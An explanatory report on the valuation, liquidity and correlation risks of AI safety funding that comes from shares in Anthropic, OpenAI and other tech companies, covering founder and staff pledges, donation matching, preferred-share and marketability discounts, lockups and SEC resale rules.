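# Valuation, liquidity and correlation risks of AI safety funding that comes from company shares

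## How company shares become money for AI safety

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is done by nonprofits that depend on grants, and a large part of the money that donors have given or promised them comes from shares in AI and technology companies. The biggest of these fortunes consist of lab equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in a company that builds the most capable AI models. The two most important companies here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

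A charity can't pay salaries in shares, so the shares have to be turned into cash. The owner needs permission to transfer them, someone has to buy them, and a donor has to decide to give the proceeds to AI safety rather than to malaria nets or a university. Each step can reduce the amount or delay it for years.

### From a share grant to a research grant

An engineer who joins an AI company may receive part of their pay as equity, such as stock options or restricted stock units. Stock options give the engineer the right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted, so they are worth exercising only if the share price rises above that level. Restricted stock units are the company's promise to deliver shares once the engineer has met certain conditions, usually a period of service. Meeting the conditions is called vesting, and an engineer who leaves early normally forfeits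 whatever has not vested.

The engineer usually ends up with common stock. Outside investors in a private company more often buy preferred stock, which gives them first claim, up to a set amount, on the proceeds if another firm buys the company or it closes down. A common share can therefore be worth less than investors paid per share in the latest funding round.

Holders may be unable to sell or donate shares even after they vest, because private companies commonly require holders to get their consent before transferring stock to anyone, including a charity. Some companies arrange a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company or its investors buy shares from staff and other holders at a set price. The other main opportunity to sell comes with an initial public offering (IPO), in which the company sells shares to the public and lists them on an exchange, but existing holders have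 usually agreed to a lockup, which bars them from selling for a period after the listing.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported a lockup of up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders. The lockup prevents many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

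Once the engineer is free to sell the share, they can sell it, pay the tax and donate the cash, or they can donate the share itself. Donors who give shares often use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that holds a completed gift while the donor recommends grants from it. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. A richer donor may set up a private foundation, a charity that is usually funded by one person or family and is subject to stricter US tax rules. The fund or foundation eventually sells the share, and the safety organisation the donor picks receives the cash.

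A donor-advised fund has no deadline for the last step. As Canelakes pointed out, US rules don't require these accounts to pay out money each year, so an employee may no longer legally own the shares while the organisation they have in mind waits years for the money.

### Promises and completed gifts

A pledge is a promise to give later, which may or may not be binding. A gift is complete once the donor has handed over the asset and can't take it back. Reports of AI wealth going to charity often add the two together, which matters in Anthropic's case because the largest sum is also the least certain.

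Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, have each pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put their joint holding at roughly 1.69 billion shares. At the price of the last private funding round, those shares were worth about $99.3 billion and the pledged part about $79.4 billion. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, a price at which the pledged part was worth $112 billion.

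In its registration papers for the offering, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They could use charities, foundations, donor-advised funds or something else. They should have little reason to keep their stock for fear of losing control of the company, as founders often do. A special share gives a company of the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and Sataua noted that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still have a say in how that company votes.

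Staff donations are more dependable, because Anthropic matches them with shares of its own. In its 2022 job listings, Anthropic offered three shares for each one donated, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. New recruits now get one for one, on up to a quarter of the grant, according to Anthropic's recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*. Longer-serving employees keep the old ratio. If an employee gives 100 shares, charity therefore receives 400 under the old ratio and 200 under the new one. At the closing price on 23 November 2026 ($87.64), 400 shares were worth about $35,000.

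About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-matching program. Canelakes cited a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, both valued at $95 a share. The average match is therefore 2.3 to 1. If every pledge is matched at either the old ratio or the new one, about two thirds of the pledged stock must come from people on the old terms. The matching money depends heavily on a fairly small group of early employees, and it won't grow in proportion to the company's headcount.

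The matching shares are non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class N shares generally convert into ordinary Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should lose nothing by receiving them. Anthropic issues stock for the match, which dilutes other shareholders. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for the match.

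### The other large holders

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its own Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. These shares should not be counted as AI safety money. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety research inside the business, and gave the effect of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might address. The fund is a wholly owned company rather than a registered charity, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for distributions.

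The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already owns its stake. Unlike the founders' shares, its shares don't depend on anyone keeping a promise to donate them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the holding at the end of 2025 into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. A briefing by AI Coachella Valley (2026) put the stake at about 26% of OpenAI, or roughly $220 billion at the valuation investors agreed to in March 2026.

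The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, around one dollar for every 4,000 it held. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing. Safety work competes with medicine and other aims for those grants. Of the three initial programmes listed on the foundation's website, AI Resilience is the closest to AI safety, and it covers technical work both to reduce AI's risks and to increase its benefits.

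OpenAI's staff also hold equity, but what they intend to give is far less clear than at Anthropic, where the public offering revealed the terms of the donation scheme.

Two sources of money predate the present boom. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna funded their giving with technology shares, through their foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reported that, according to a spokesperson quoted in *The New York Times*, the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, though they have not disclosed which one. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, also invested early in Anthropic and has long donated to AI safety groups.

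### Paper wealth and yearly spending

The table puts every Anthropic holding at the same price, $87.64 a share. The OpenAI figure is from the end of 2025.

| Holding | What the figure covers | Paper value | State of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders | 80% of their shares, from the count in Sataua | $118 billion | Revocable pledge |
| Anthropic staff | Estimated pledged shares, from Canelakes | $21 billion | Mixture of pledges and gifts |
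| Anthropic's match | Shares the company would add to staff pledges | $49 billion | Follows staff donations |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company | $74 billion | In a company-owned fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | Equity and share rights, from EconoTimes | $167 billion | Owned by the nonprofit |

These come to about $430 billion. The AI safety field's annual spending is harder to estimate, since the total depends on whether one counts only grants or also includes the safety teams inside AI companies and the work of government institutes. Coefficient Giving's record offers a rough guide. Pollard reported that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, an average of $600 million to $700 million a year. That average includes global health, animal welfare and everything else it supports, so the average for AI safety alone must be much lower. It also excludes every other funder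 and, because it covers so many years, may understate Coefficient Giving's current spending.

On this crude measure the holdings are more than 600 times the yearly grants of a major funder across all its causes. But the comparison sets a stock of wealth against a yearly flow, and almost none of the wealth is earmarked for safety. A more useful sum is:

*yearly safety money = shares × sale price × fraction actually given × fraction going to AI safety ÷ years of giving*

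If the founders honour half of their pledge, direct a tenth of that to AI safety and spread it over ten years, AI safety would receive about $590 million a year at $87.64 a share. That is close to Coefficient Giving's annual average for all causes combined. At half the share price, it would be $295 million. These fractions are only illustrative, but they show why so many people take the prospect seriously even after discounting it heavily. The share price may not be the biggest unknown, because it would take a bad slump to halve it, while the fraction going to safety could plausibly be 1% or 30%.

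AI safety organisations face plenty of competition for this money. Pollard found global poverty and animal welfare charities preparing for the same donors, and quoted a widely shared estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That estimate covers all causes and measures intended rather than actual giving. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". His warning applies to AI safety, where organisations would have to grow quickly to use such sums well.

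### Valuation, liquidity and correlation risk

Valuation risk is the danger that shares will sell for less than donors and charities had planned on. In Anthropic's first days on the market, for example, the stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. The value of a donor's promise to give a safety group 10,000 shares would have fallen from about $1.1 million to about $876,000 in two trading days, a drop of 21%, even though nothing had gone wrong at the company.

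Liquidity risk is the danger that a holder can't turn shares into cash when the money is needed. For example, a research institute might have to meet payroll in January 2027 while its main donor's $5 million of Anthropic stock is under lockup until spring. Even if the share price doubled, the institute would miss payroll unless the donor had other money or could borrow against the shares.

Correlation risk is the danger that several funders lose money at the same time for the same reason. Suppose a safety organisation has three donors: an Anthropic engineer, the OpenAI Foundation and a family with a fortune in Meta, Facebook's parent company. If businesses decide that they have overspent on AI, all three could become poorer in the same month. Concentration risk is the danger of depending on one asset, but correlation risk can exist even when each donor holds a different stock. AI-related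 shares don't always move together. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6% after Jensen Huang returned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic fell by 1.4%. But one unusual day is weak evidence about a slump, when investors tend to sell a whole sector at once.

The risks also worsen one another. When prices fall, buyers of private shares become scarce and companies postpone tender offers and listings. A donor's stock may then be worth less and be harder to sell at the same time as other donors are cutting back.

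## What a private share is worth to a charity

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company promises a safety group 10,000 shares just after investors paid $100 a share. If the group budgets for $1 million, it will probably raise less than that, because the investors bought a better kind of share than the engineer owns and only a small part of the company. The group may also have to wait months or years before it can sell.

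Press reports make the same mistake on a larger scale when they quote a private company's headline, or post-money, valuation. This figure is the price per share in the latest funding round multiplied by the total number of shares, including those staff could still get by using their options, so it values every share as if it were one of the newest.

### Why common shares are worth less

*Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much preferred shares' first claim on sale proceeds can matter. Investors pay $5 million for 5 million preferred shares in a startup, and the founders keep 5 million common shares. At $1 a share, the headline valuation is $10 million. If another firm later buys the startup, the investors can use their first claim to take back their $5 million, or convert to common stock and take half of the proceeds.

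| Sale price of the company | Each preferred share receives | Each common share receives |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $0.80 | nothing |
| $8 million | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| $10 million | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $20 million | $2.00 | $2.00 |

A common share never pays more than a preferred share and sometimes pays less, so it must be worth less today. To calculate how much less, Agarwal and colleagues treat each claim as a bundle of call options, which are rights to buy something at a fixed price. The founders get nothing from the first $5 million, everything from the next $5 million and half of the rest. That is the same as owning an option to buy the company for $5 million and having sold half of an option to buy it for $10 million.

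The example then applies the usual option-pricing formula, assuming an interest rate of 3%, an average wait of five years and a volatility of 90% a year. Volatility is the standard deviation of a price's yearly returns, a measure of how widely the price swings. The last step is to find the company value at which a preferred share is worth the $1 that investors paid. That value is $8.75 million rather than $10 million, and it makes a common share worth 75 cents.

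Later funding rounds can widen the gap. In a second example, new investors pay $2 a share for 5 million shares that rank ahead of all the others. The headline valuation is now $30 million, but the earlier preferred shares are worth $1.36 each and the common shares $1.26. The three groups of shares are together worth about $23 million, and a donated common share is worth 37% less than the $2 headline price.

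Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) applied a similar model to real unicorns, which are private startups with headline valuations of at least $1 billion. They used each company's funding history to estimate its total value. The estimates were well below the headline valuations. By these estimates, many of the companies were worth less than $1 billion when they first reached that headline valuation.

Professional investors often seem to ignore the difference. Agarwal and colleagues compared the values that US mutual funds publish for their private holdings, mostly older preferred shares, with values from their own model. In the model, the newest shares were worth 48.5% more than the older ones, but the funds valued the two almost equally, so their values for the older shares were 43% above the model's. In the third quarter of 2018, the funds reported about $7.1 billion for holdings worth $4.8 billion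 in the model.

These results depend on the model, which assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price. But its other assumptions would have to change a great deal to close the gap. For instance, volatility would have to exceed 300%, or the wait would have to exceed 15 years. However, Gornall and Strebulaev (2022) later found that the values funds reported for older shares had no significant relation to the model's values. Either the funds neglect the contracts or the model omits something they care about. The first explanation looks more likely, because reported values are closer to the model's when funds have longer experience of startups or have just seen a company raise money at a lower price than before.

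Mutual funds appear to have paid more than the model value when they bought older shares from other holders, and a charity selling to such a buyer would receive the difference. It would be unwise to count on this premium in a slump, when buyers have more reason to read the contracts.

The gap is probably smaller at a giant AI company than at a young startup, because the latest investors' claim is small relative to the company's value. OpenAI's most recent investors put in $122 billion at a headline valuation of $852 billion. Suppose they held a simple right to get that money back first, and another firm bought OpenAI for $426 billion, half the headline valuation. The investors would take $122 billion, and everyone else would receive about 42% of the headline price per share instead of 50%. The founders in the first example would lose far more, since a sale at half the headline valuation would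 leave them with nothing.

A public offering normally removes the problem, because preferred shares convert into common stock just before the company lists. Donors with Anthropic shares no longer have to worry about it, but those with OpenAI shares still might. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September 2026 that the company would not list until 2027.

### Small sales and large holdings

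A funding round sets a price for the few shares that change hands. In October 2025, OpenAI staff sold investors up to $10 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation, so trades in at most 2% of the company set the price for the rest. Anthropic's public offering raised more money than any other in history but involved only 980 million shares, or about 6% of the company, counting every share that options and similar rights could create.

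The founders of Anthropic have pledged about 1.35 billion shares, more than the company sold in the offering. Staff pledges, the company's match and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund bring the total to roughly 3 billion. The market could probably absorb these shares easily over ten years, at about 300 million a year. If most of them reached the market in a single year, buyers would very likely demand a lower price.

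Valuers call the resulting loss a blockage discount. The IRS's *Discount for Lack of Marketability* (2009), a guide for the US tax agency's valuation staff, tells them to watch for this discount when a block is large compared with a stock's normal daily trading. The guide, which does not represent the agency's official position, also notes that companies often sell big blocks privately below the market price, even when the buyer is free to resell the shares at once.

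A charity with 10,000 Anthropic shares could sell them on an ordinary morning without noticeably moving the price. The effect of a sale on the price matters for the founders and above all for the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake is so large that multiplying it by the latest price is a poor guide to what a quick sale would raise.

### Four prices for one company

A private company's stock can have several prices at once, and a donor may quote any of them in good faith.

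| Price | Who sets it | Usual type of share | Main weakness as a guide to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round | New investors | Newest preferred | Too high for common stock |
| Tender offer | The company and invited buyers | Staff's common stock | Open only to some holders, up to a limit |
| Tax valuation | An appraiser hired by the company | Common | Nobody has offered to buy at this price |
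| Secondary market | Individual buyers and sellers | Whatever the seller owns | Few trades, and the company may block them |

The tax valuation is the one outsiders are least likely to know. Under section 409A of the US tax code, employees can face an extra 20% tax if their company grants them options with an exercise price below the market value of its common stock. Companies therefore pay an appraiser to estimate that value. A low estimate benefits employees, who will pay less to exercise their options, and the appraiser can justify one because common stock lacks the investors' protections and is hard to sell. An engineer might see $60 a share in their option papers while newspapers report $100, and both figures could be reasonable because they measure different things. To claim a tax deduction for donating the shares, the engineer needs a separate appraisal, which has its own rules.

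In a secondary trade, a shareholder sells shares to another investor, often through a broker or an online marketplace such as EquityZen. The price may be above or below the price in the last funding round. Buyers usually know less about the company than its lead investors do, and a few eager buyers can push the price well above what someone selling a larger stake could get.

The prices also go out of date at different speeds. OpenAI's April 2025 funding round valued it at $300 billion, and an employee share sale six months later valued it at $500 billion. A charity still using the April figure in October would have valued its shares 40% below what employees were getting for theirs. The headline price can therefore also be too low, especially when a company is growing quickly and has not raised money for a while.

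Mutual funds have the same difficulty. In an earlier paper, *Private company valuations by mutual funds*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues found that funds put considerably different values on their private holdings, rarely updated them, and changed them sharply when the company raised more money. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2023, fund families with better access to information updated their valuations more often. So the value of a donor's private shares can look steady for months only because nobody has updated it.

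The price in a recent tender offer is usually the best guide for a budget, because it is what buyers paid in cash for the kind of share that staff own. It is less useful if the charity could not have taken part in the offer.

### The cost of having to wait

The marketability discount is the reduction in a share's value because its owner can't sell it right away. In 1993 David Chaffe proposed calculating it using put options. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a future date. Suppose the engineer's shares trade at $100 but the engineer can't sell them for six months. A put at $100 would let the engineer sell at that price even if the shares dropped to $60, and the engineer could ignore the option if they rose to $150. Stout's *DLOMs Common Valuation Approaches to the Illiquidity Discount* explains Chaffe's reasoning that a holder who buys such an option has in effect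 bought marketability, so the discount should equal the option's price.

If the interest rate is zero and the fixed price equals today's price, the standard Black-Scholes formula for a put reduces to:

*discount = N(σ√T ÷ 2) − N(−σ√T ÷ 2)*

Here σ is volatility, T is the wait in years, and N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. The formula therefore measures the area under the middle of the curve, in a strip whose width is σ√T. The curve is about 0.4 high at its centre, so as long as the strip is narrow:

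*discount ≈ 0.4 × volatility × √years*

With 70% volatility and a six-month wait, the discount is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.71, or about 20%. A one-year wait, like the maximum lockup for Anthropic's co-founders, gives 28%. Doubling the wait raises the discount by only about 40%, because the discount grows with the square root of time. Volatility matters more, and the six-month discount would be 14% at 50% volatility and 25% at 90%. Anthropic's stock has traded for too short a time to tell which volatility figure fits it best.

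Chaffe's estimates were 28% to 41% for a two-year wait, using volatilities of 60% to 90%. The shortcut gives higher figures, 34% to 51%, mainly because it leaves out interest. A put's owner receives the fixed price only at the end, so a higher interest rate makes that payment worth less today.

Other models start from the same idea but assume a different sort of holder. In 1995, Francis Longstaff imagined an investor with perfect timing who, without the restriction, would have sold on the best day of the period. This sets an upper limit on the discount. In the IRS guide's table, the limit is about 46% for 180 days at 70% volatility. For two years at the same volatility, it is 107%, an impossible discount because a share can't be worth less than zero.

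Finnerty's *An average-strike put option model of the marketability discount* (2012) assumes instead that the holder has no skill at timing and, if free to trade, would have got roughly the average price over the period. The restriction therefore takes away only the right to swap the final price for that average. The average usually ends up closer to the final price than the starting price does, so this right is worth less than Chaffe's put. With zero interest, its value is approximately Chaffe's discount divided by the square root of three, or about 11% for six months at 70% volatility.

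Finnerty's holder sounds much more like a typical donor than Longstaff's does. Even Chaffe's version arguably gives the holder too much, since a put protects them from a fall while leaving them all the gains, and someone who is merely free to sell has to choose between the two. The IRS guide reports a related criticism of a similar method, which is that an investor could buy a put and pay for it by selling a call, giving up any gains above a set price. If interest is zero and both options are set at today's price, they cost the same and the protection is free. The reply is that holders of private shares generally can't trade either option. Chaffe regarded his figures as a minimum because his formula covers options that the owner can use only on the last day.

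Experts therefore disagree even about whether the usual discounts are too high or too low. Anderson (2024), in *Empirical Tests of a Sequential Decision Problem Approach to Marketability Discounts*, objects that the usual methods can produce discounts from 5% to 40% for the same company. His alternative models a business owner's decisions under changing economic conditions and produces discounts from near zero to over 60%. He concludes that the common range of 20% to 30% is too high for many well-traded companies and too low for many young ones. Studies of long-dated options on public companies have also found smaller discounts, with one-year medians of 8.3% for the safest firms and 17% for the riskiest. For a large listed company with a known lockup date, a 20% discount for a six-month wait is probably cautious.

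The formula is harder to apply to a private company with no fixed listing date, because nobody knows how many years to put in it. Five years after a mutual fund first invested in them, 45% of the startups that Agarwal and colleagues followed had gone public and about 40% were still private. If OpenAI's shareholders had to wait 18 months to sell, allowing for a listing in 2027 and a lockup after it, the shortcut would give a discount of about a third.

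### From $1 million to $680,000

The safety group can now correct its budget. At the headline price of $100, the engineer's 10,000 shares come to $1 million. An assumed 15% reduction because the shares are common stock leaves $850,000. A 20% reduction for the six-month wait applies to what remains, so the final figure is $680,000. (Adding the percentages together and taking off 35% would give $650,000, which counts part of the loss twice.)

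| Method for the delay | Discount | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Finnerty's average price | 11% | about $755,000 |
| Chaffe's put option | 20% | $680,000 |
| Longstaff's perfect timing | 46% | about $460,000 |

The $680,000 is an estimate of what the holding is worth today, not a forecast of the cash the group will receive. If the group waits and the share price doesn't change, it will get the full value of a common share. The 20% discount is roughly what it would cost to transfer the risk to someone else until then. A group that must sign two-year employment contracts this month would be wise to plan on $680,000 or less. A group with a year of reserves can treat the gift as worth closer to $850,000.

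Both reductions can also disappear. A listing would turn the investors' preferred shares into common stock, and the end of the lockup would let the group sell. After that, the group can value its shares at the market price, which by then might be $40 or $200.

### What has happened to the labs' valuations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown so fast that a valuation has rarely stayed current for a year.

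| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | | $29 billion |
| October 2024 | | $157 billion |
| March–April 2025 | $61.5 billion | $300 billion |
| September–October 2025 | $183 billion | $500 billion |
| February–April 2026 | $380 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | |
| November 2026 | $1.4 trillion | |

Donors' shares gained less than these valuations did, because part of each increase is money that new investors put in. Anthropic's valuation rose about 154% between February and May 2026, from $380 billion to $965 billion, but the May figure includes $65 billion of new investment. Without that money, the company was worth $900 billion, so each share gained at most about 137%.

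OpenAI's figures for early 2026 are more misleading. In February it announced investments at a valuation of $730 billion, and by April the figure was $852 billion. A share was worth the same under both figures, because the whole 17% increase is the $122 billion that investors paid in.

The same confusion affects estimates of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. AI Coachella Valley put it at roughly $220 billion by multiplying a 26% holding by the $852 billion valuation. But the 26% dates from October 2025, and shares issued to new investors since then have diluted the foundation to around 22.5%, which is worth about $192 billion at the same valuation. The estimate is therefore about $28 billion too high. The foundation didn't lose money through the dilution, because it now owns a smaller part of a company with more cash.

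Even a public offering doesn't settle which valuation is right. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic's roughly 13.2 billion Class A and Class N shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. The $1.4 trillion in the table also includes unissued shares that holders of options and similar rights could claim. A charity can avoid this problem by asking how many shares it will get and what each one sells for.

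The figures investors use to price a share can also change. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current pace of sales projected over a year) had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the real figure was about $50 billion. Its sources said someone had adjusted the higher number to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

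At $852 billion, OpenAI was worth about 12 times revenue using the $70 billion figure and 17 times using the $50 billion figure. An investor willing to pay only 12 times revenue would have cut the valuation by 29%, to about $610 billion, even though OpenAI had lost no customers. Few investors are that mechanical, and those with access to the company's accounts may never have believed the $70 billion figure. But an outsider who compared the two labs using $50 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic's own figure would be comparing revenue measured in two different ways, which would make OpenAI look more expensive than it was.

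Reported profits can be even harder to interpret. Anthropic lost about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, several times its revenue. Most of this was a paper loss that came from the company's rising valuation, which increased the value of securities that investors could convert into shares.

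## When the shares can be sold: tender offers, lockups and resale limits

The discount for a delayed sale depends on how long the owner has to wait, which the owner seldom chooses. While a company is private, its management largely decides who can sell and when. After it lists, the lockup, the company's trading calendar and US securities law can each set a different earliest sale date, and the owner has to wait for the last of these.

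### Before the company lists

Some private companies require both years of service and a second condition, such as a public offering, before restricted stock units vest, according to *Early lock-up releases* (2025), a guide from Cooley, a law firm that works on technology listings. If the second condition is a public offering, an engineer with four years' service would have no shares from these units to donate until the company listed. Part of the stock also goes to income tax when the units turn into shares. If tax took 35%, 10,000 units would produce 6,500 shares.

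When an engineer finds an outside buyer for their shares, the company, and sometimes its investors, may have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms the outsider offered. The engineer gets the same money either way, but the process takes time, and outsiders have less reason to work out a careful bid if the company can take the shares at that price. A donation has no price to match, so the usual obstacle is needing the company's consent.

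That leaves the tender offer, where the company chooses the date, the eligible sellers and the maximum amount. When holders offer more than the maximum, buyers commonly take the same fraction from each. If OpenAI's staff had offered $15 billion of stock in the $10 billion sale of October 2025, an engineer who offered $300,000 of stock to fund a safety group would have sold $200,000 with that method. The rest would have had to wait for another tender, which the company has no duty to hold.

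A charity that already owns shares may not be allowed to sell them in a tender offer, so an employee who wants to fund a gift through a tender should check the rules before donating the stock. If only staff can take part, selling the shares first and giving the cash gets money to the charity sooner, though the employee will usually owe tax on the gain.

### How lockups work

A lockup is a contract rather than a law. Underwriters (the banks that manage a public offering) ask for it because a rush of sales by existing holders could push down the price just after new investors have bought. It generally covers everyone who held stock before the offering, so a charity that received shares earlier would probably be bound too.

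The longest lockup, counted from Anthropic's first day of trading, ends around 18 May 2027 for most holders and around 19 November 2027 for the co-founders. Pollard reported that many employees cannot avoid the lockup by donating their shares.

These are maximum periods, and many technology companies have let holders sell part of their stock sooner. Cooley gives several examples, as does *Locked Out* (2026), an article by Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors.

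| Company | First early release | Extra release if the price is high |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | 25% after 91 days | |
| DoorDash | 40% after 91 days | |
| Cerebras | 7.5% for non-executive staff on day one | 7.5% on day two |
| SpaceX | Up to 20% after the first quarterly results | 10% at the same time |

SpaceX is the closest comparison for Anthropic. It has owned the AI company xAI since February 2026, according to SpaceX's draft registration statement, so its shares are also a stake in an AI lab. After the first release from the lockup, holders could sell further portions every 10 to 20 days, and the last staged restriction ends on 8 December 2026. Elon Musk must wait 366 days, with no early release. BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX to allow early share resale before usual six-month lock-up* (2026) reported that other significant investors had also agreed to wait 366 days.

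The extra 10% would become available for sale only if SpaceX's stock traded at least 30% above its $135 offering price, at $175.50 or more, on five of the ten trading days before the results. Fortune (2026) reported a peak of $226 soon after the listing and a price of about $162 in early July. A donor with 10,000 eligible shares could have expected to sell 3,000 of them in August based on the peak price, but only 2,000 based on the July price.

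Price triggers let a donor sell before the lockup ends if the shares have done well. This is awkward for charities, because a safety group with fixed salaries would rather get cash early when the shares have done badly. The group should therefore budget on the last date in the donor's lockup agreement and not count on receiving money sooner.

Investors who buy after a listing have their own reasons to dislike early releases. Cohen Milstein objects that such releases make it harder for these investors to sue over a misleading offering document. US law requires them to show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes very hard once existing holders' shares are mixed in. Cooley also found institutional investors sceptical of unusual lockups, and expected companies to move back somewhat towards the standard 180 days.

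### Trading windows

Employees may not be able to sell as soon as the lockup ends. Listed companies usually forbid staff to trade company shares for some weeks before quarterly results, when insiders may already know how the quarter went. If the lockup ends during this blackout, employees have to wait until the results are out. Companies including Lyft and Pinterest avoided the problem by ending the lockup a few days before the blackout began, and Cooley expects that arrangement to last.

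Staff can also schedule sales in advance through a 10b5-1 plan, a written trading plan named after a rule of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most employees must wait 30 days between adopting a plan and making the first trade. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days, and up to 120 if the company's results come late. An Anthropic engineer who wanted a plan to start selling on 18 May 2027 would need to adopt it by 18 April, while an officer might need to do so by 18 January. A grantee could easily ask a donor about this in the new year.

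### Rule 144

Privately acquired shares are "restricted", which means the owner can sell them to the public only if the sale is registered with the SEC or exempt from registration. The usual exemption is Rule 144, whose conditions depend mainly on whether the seller is an affiliate. An affiliate is someone who controls the company or belongs to the group that does, such as a director, a senior executive or a very large shareholder.

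The SEC's *Rule 144* (2013), a guide for investors, explains that a non-affiliate, such as an ordinary employee, can sell shares freely after holding them for a year, or after six months if the company is up to date with its public reports. For stock options, the holding period starts when the employee exercises them, so someone who exercised in March 2027 could still be waiting in September, four months after the lockup. Companies often remove this wait by registering staff shares on the SEC's Form S-8.

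Restricted shares carry a notice, called a legend, that can also hold up a sale. Only the company's transfer agent (the firm that keeps its list of shareholders) can remove it, and only with the company's consent. The SEC does not step in if the company refuses.

In any three months, affiliates can sell no more than 1% of the outstanding shares of the class being sold or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks, whichever is greater. They must also sell through ordinary broker transactions and notify the SEC of all but small sales.

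Even under the 1% limit, each Anthropic founder could sell 130 million shares a quarter, worth about $11 billion at $87.64 a share, if the company's roughly 13 billion shares counted as one class. The founders' pledges average about 193 million shares each, so a founder with an average pledge could sell it in two quarters. But the rule adds together the sales of affiliates who agree to act in concert. If all seven founders sold jointly, they would need at least eleven quarters to sell their pledged shares.

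Giving the shares away doesn't immediately remove the volume limit. Under the rule as the SEC (2016) published it, a charity can count its holding period from the date an affiliate donor acquired the shares, but the two must share one volume limit for six months after the gift (a year if the company has only just begun reporting to the SEC). If a founder sold 80 million shares in a quarter when the limit was 130 million, a foundation that had just received stock from them could sell only 50 million. A foundation that remains under the founder's control may have to share the limit for longer.

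This problem would be bigger at OpenAI if it went public. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, so it would almost certainly be an affiliate. At 1% a quarter, a holding of about 22.5% would take nearly six years to sell. The foundation could sell faster if weekly trading exceeded 1% of the company's shares, or if it used a registered offering or a private deal, neither of which counts toward the limit. I doubt the limit would constrain the foundation in practice, since it has shown no sign of wanting to sell so quickly, but the limit does rule out a sudden exit through ordinary trades.

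Resale limits may loosen. The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) listed October 2026 as the target date for proposing amendments that would make Rule 144 available in more cases.

### What happens to the price

Many donors worry that the share price will drop when a lockup expires and everyone becomes free to sell. Field and Hanka (2001) tested this in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, using 1,948 US lockups from offerings between 1988 and 1997 (dates from Nowak, 2004). Over the three days around the expiry, the average stock returned 1.5% less than expected from market movements. Trading volume rose by 40% and stayed at that level. Both effects were much larger at venture-backed companies, because venture funds sold more aggressively than executives and other holders.

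The drop is puzzling because investors know the date in advance and should already have allowed for it. Field and Hanka found limited support for several explanations, but none fully accounts for the drop. Weaker evidence suggests that investors have since adjusted. In US offerings from 2000 to 2020, the fall on the day itself seems to have disappeared, while prices fell by just under 1% over the five trading days before it.

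On a gift of $1 million, a 1.5% drop costs $15,000, which would hardly justify paying for elaborate protection, even where the lockup allowed it. But the average drop may be a poor guide to Anthropic, which has venture backing and offered an unusually small part of itself, with more than ten shares outside the offering for each share in it. Some of those outside shares belong to people who won't sell in May, including the co-founders, and the effect on the price depends on how many of the other holders do.

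Facebook had a similar imbalance after it listed in May 2012 at $38 a share. By August, 421 million shares were trading and up to 1.91 billion more were due to become available by the following May, according to MPR News' *Facebook stock hits new low* (2012). Facebook staggered the releases.

| Date in 2012 | Shares released | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August | 271 million | $19.87 at the close | down more than 6% |
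| 31 October | 234 million | $21 at the opening | down 4% |
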